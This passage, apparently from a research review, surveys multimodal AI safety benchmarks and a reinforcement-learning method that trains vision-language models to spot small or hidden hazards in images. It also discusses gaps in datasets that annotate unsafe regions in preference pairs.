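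In many safety benchmark cases, the harm depends on how the visual input and the text combine, which a time span or a box cannot express. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) includes images and questions that three annotators judged harmless separately but unsafe together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) tests models on a similar problem and has people judge a response's safety and usefulness separately. *Video-SafetyBench* (2025) pairs each video with both a harmful and a benign question, so the video alone doesn't determine the right response.

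Some hazards are in a specific part of the image. For *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated 1,200 images in which the danger is small or partly hidden. In one example, a user asks whether the liquid in a bottle with a faded label is probably just water and could be used to rinse the glassware, but the label still has faint traces of "HNO3", the formula for nitric acid.

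The model can zoom in on part of the image before it answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it for a crop that a version of CLIP matches to a known hazard term, and for an answer that names the hazard and explains the risk. Nobody has to draw a box. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 57.1% to 91.4% on chemical hazards and from 17.9% to 86.7% on industrial ones. Removing the reward for the crop lowered accuracy, but removing the reward for the explanation lowered it much more.

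A baseline that revises its answer through written reflection scored three to six points below the full method, a difference of only two or three images with 60 test images per category. But the prompt for the reflection step includes the list of hazards, which would not be available in practice, so the baseline's score doesn't show that text alone is enough. The grading also requires an answer to name a listed hazard, so it doesn't measure how often the trained model warns about harmless scenes.

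Xu and colleagues use rewards, not preference pairs. Other safety work also has some of the necessary parts:

| Work | What it locates or labels | How it uses this |
|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | Clips with unsafe events | To detect and explain unsafe video |
| ShieldCLIP | Whether the text or the image is unsafe | To train a safer image-text model |
| Unified Safe In-context Image Generation | Unsafe regions, found by a segmentation model | To limit unsafe content during generation |

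*SafeWatch* (2024) comes closest to marking times, because it divides a video into clips based on unsafe events. In *ShieldCLIP* (2026), human judgements agreed with the automatic labels for 86% of captions and 81% of images, but the labels don't show which part of an image is unsafe. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) needs only a few examples of unsafe regions, but it warns that its region finder may be less reliable for abstract concepts. Humiliation, for example, may depend on the whole scene, which would make it harder to outline than a weapon.

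The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes preference pairs in which one image is safer than the other. It separately describes fine-tuning that changes only the problematic region. No published dataset seems to combine the two by having people mark the images or videos in safety preference pairs. Such marks could help with a hidden label or a weapon in the background. For the house key, annotators would have to record why the answer is harmful, since the key itself is harmless.
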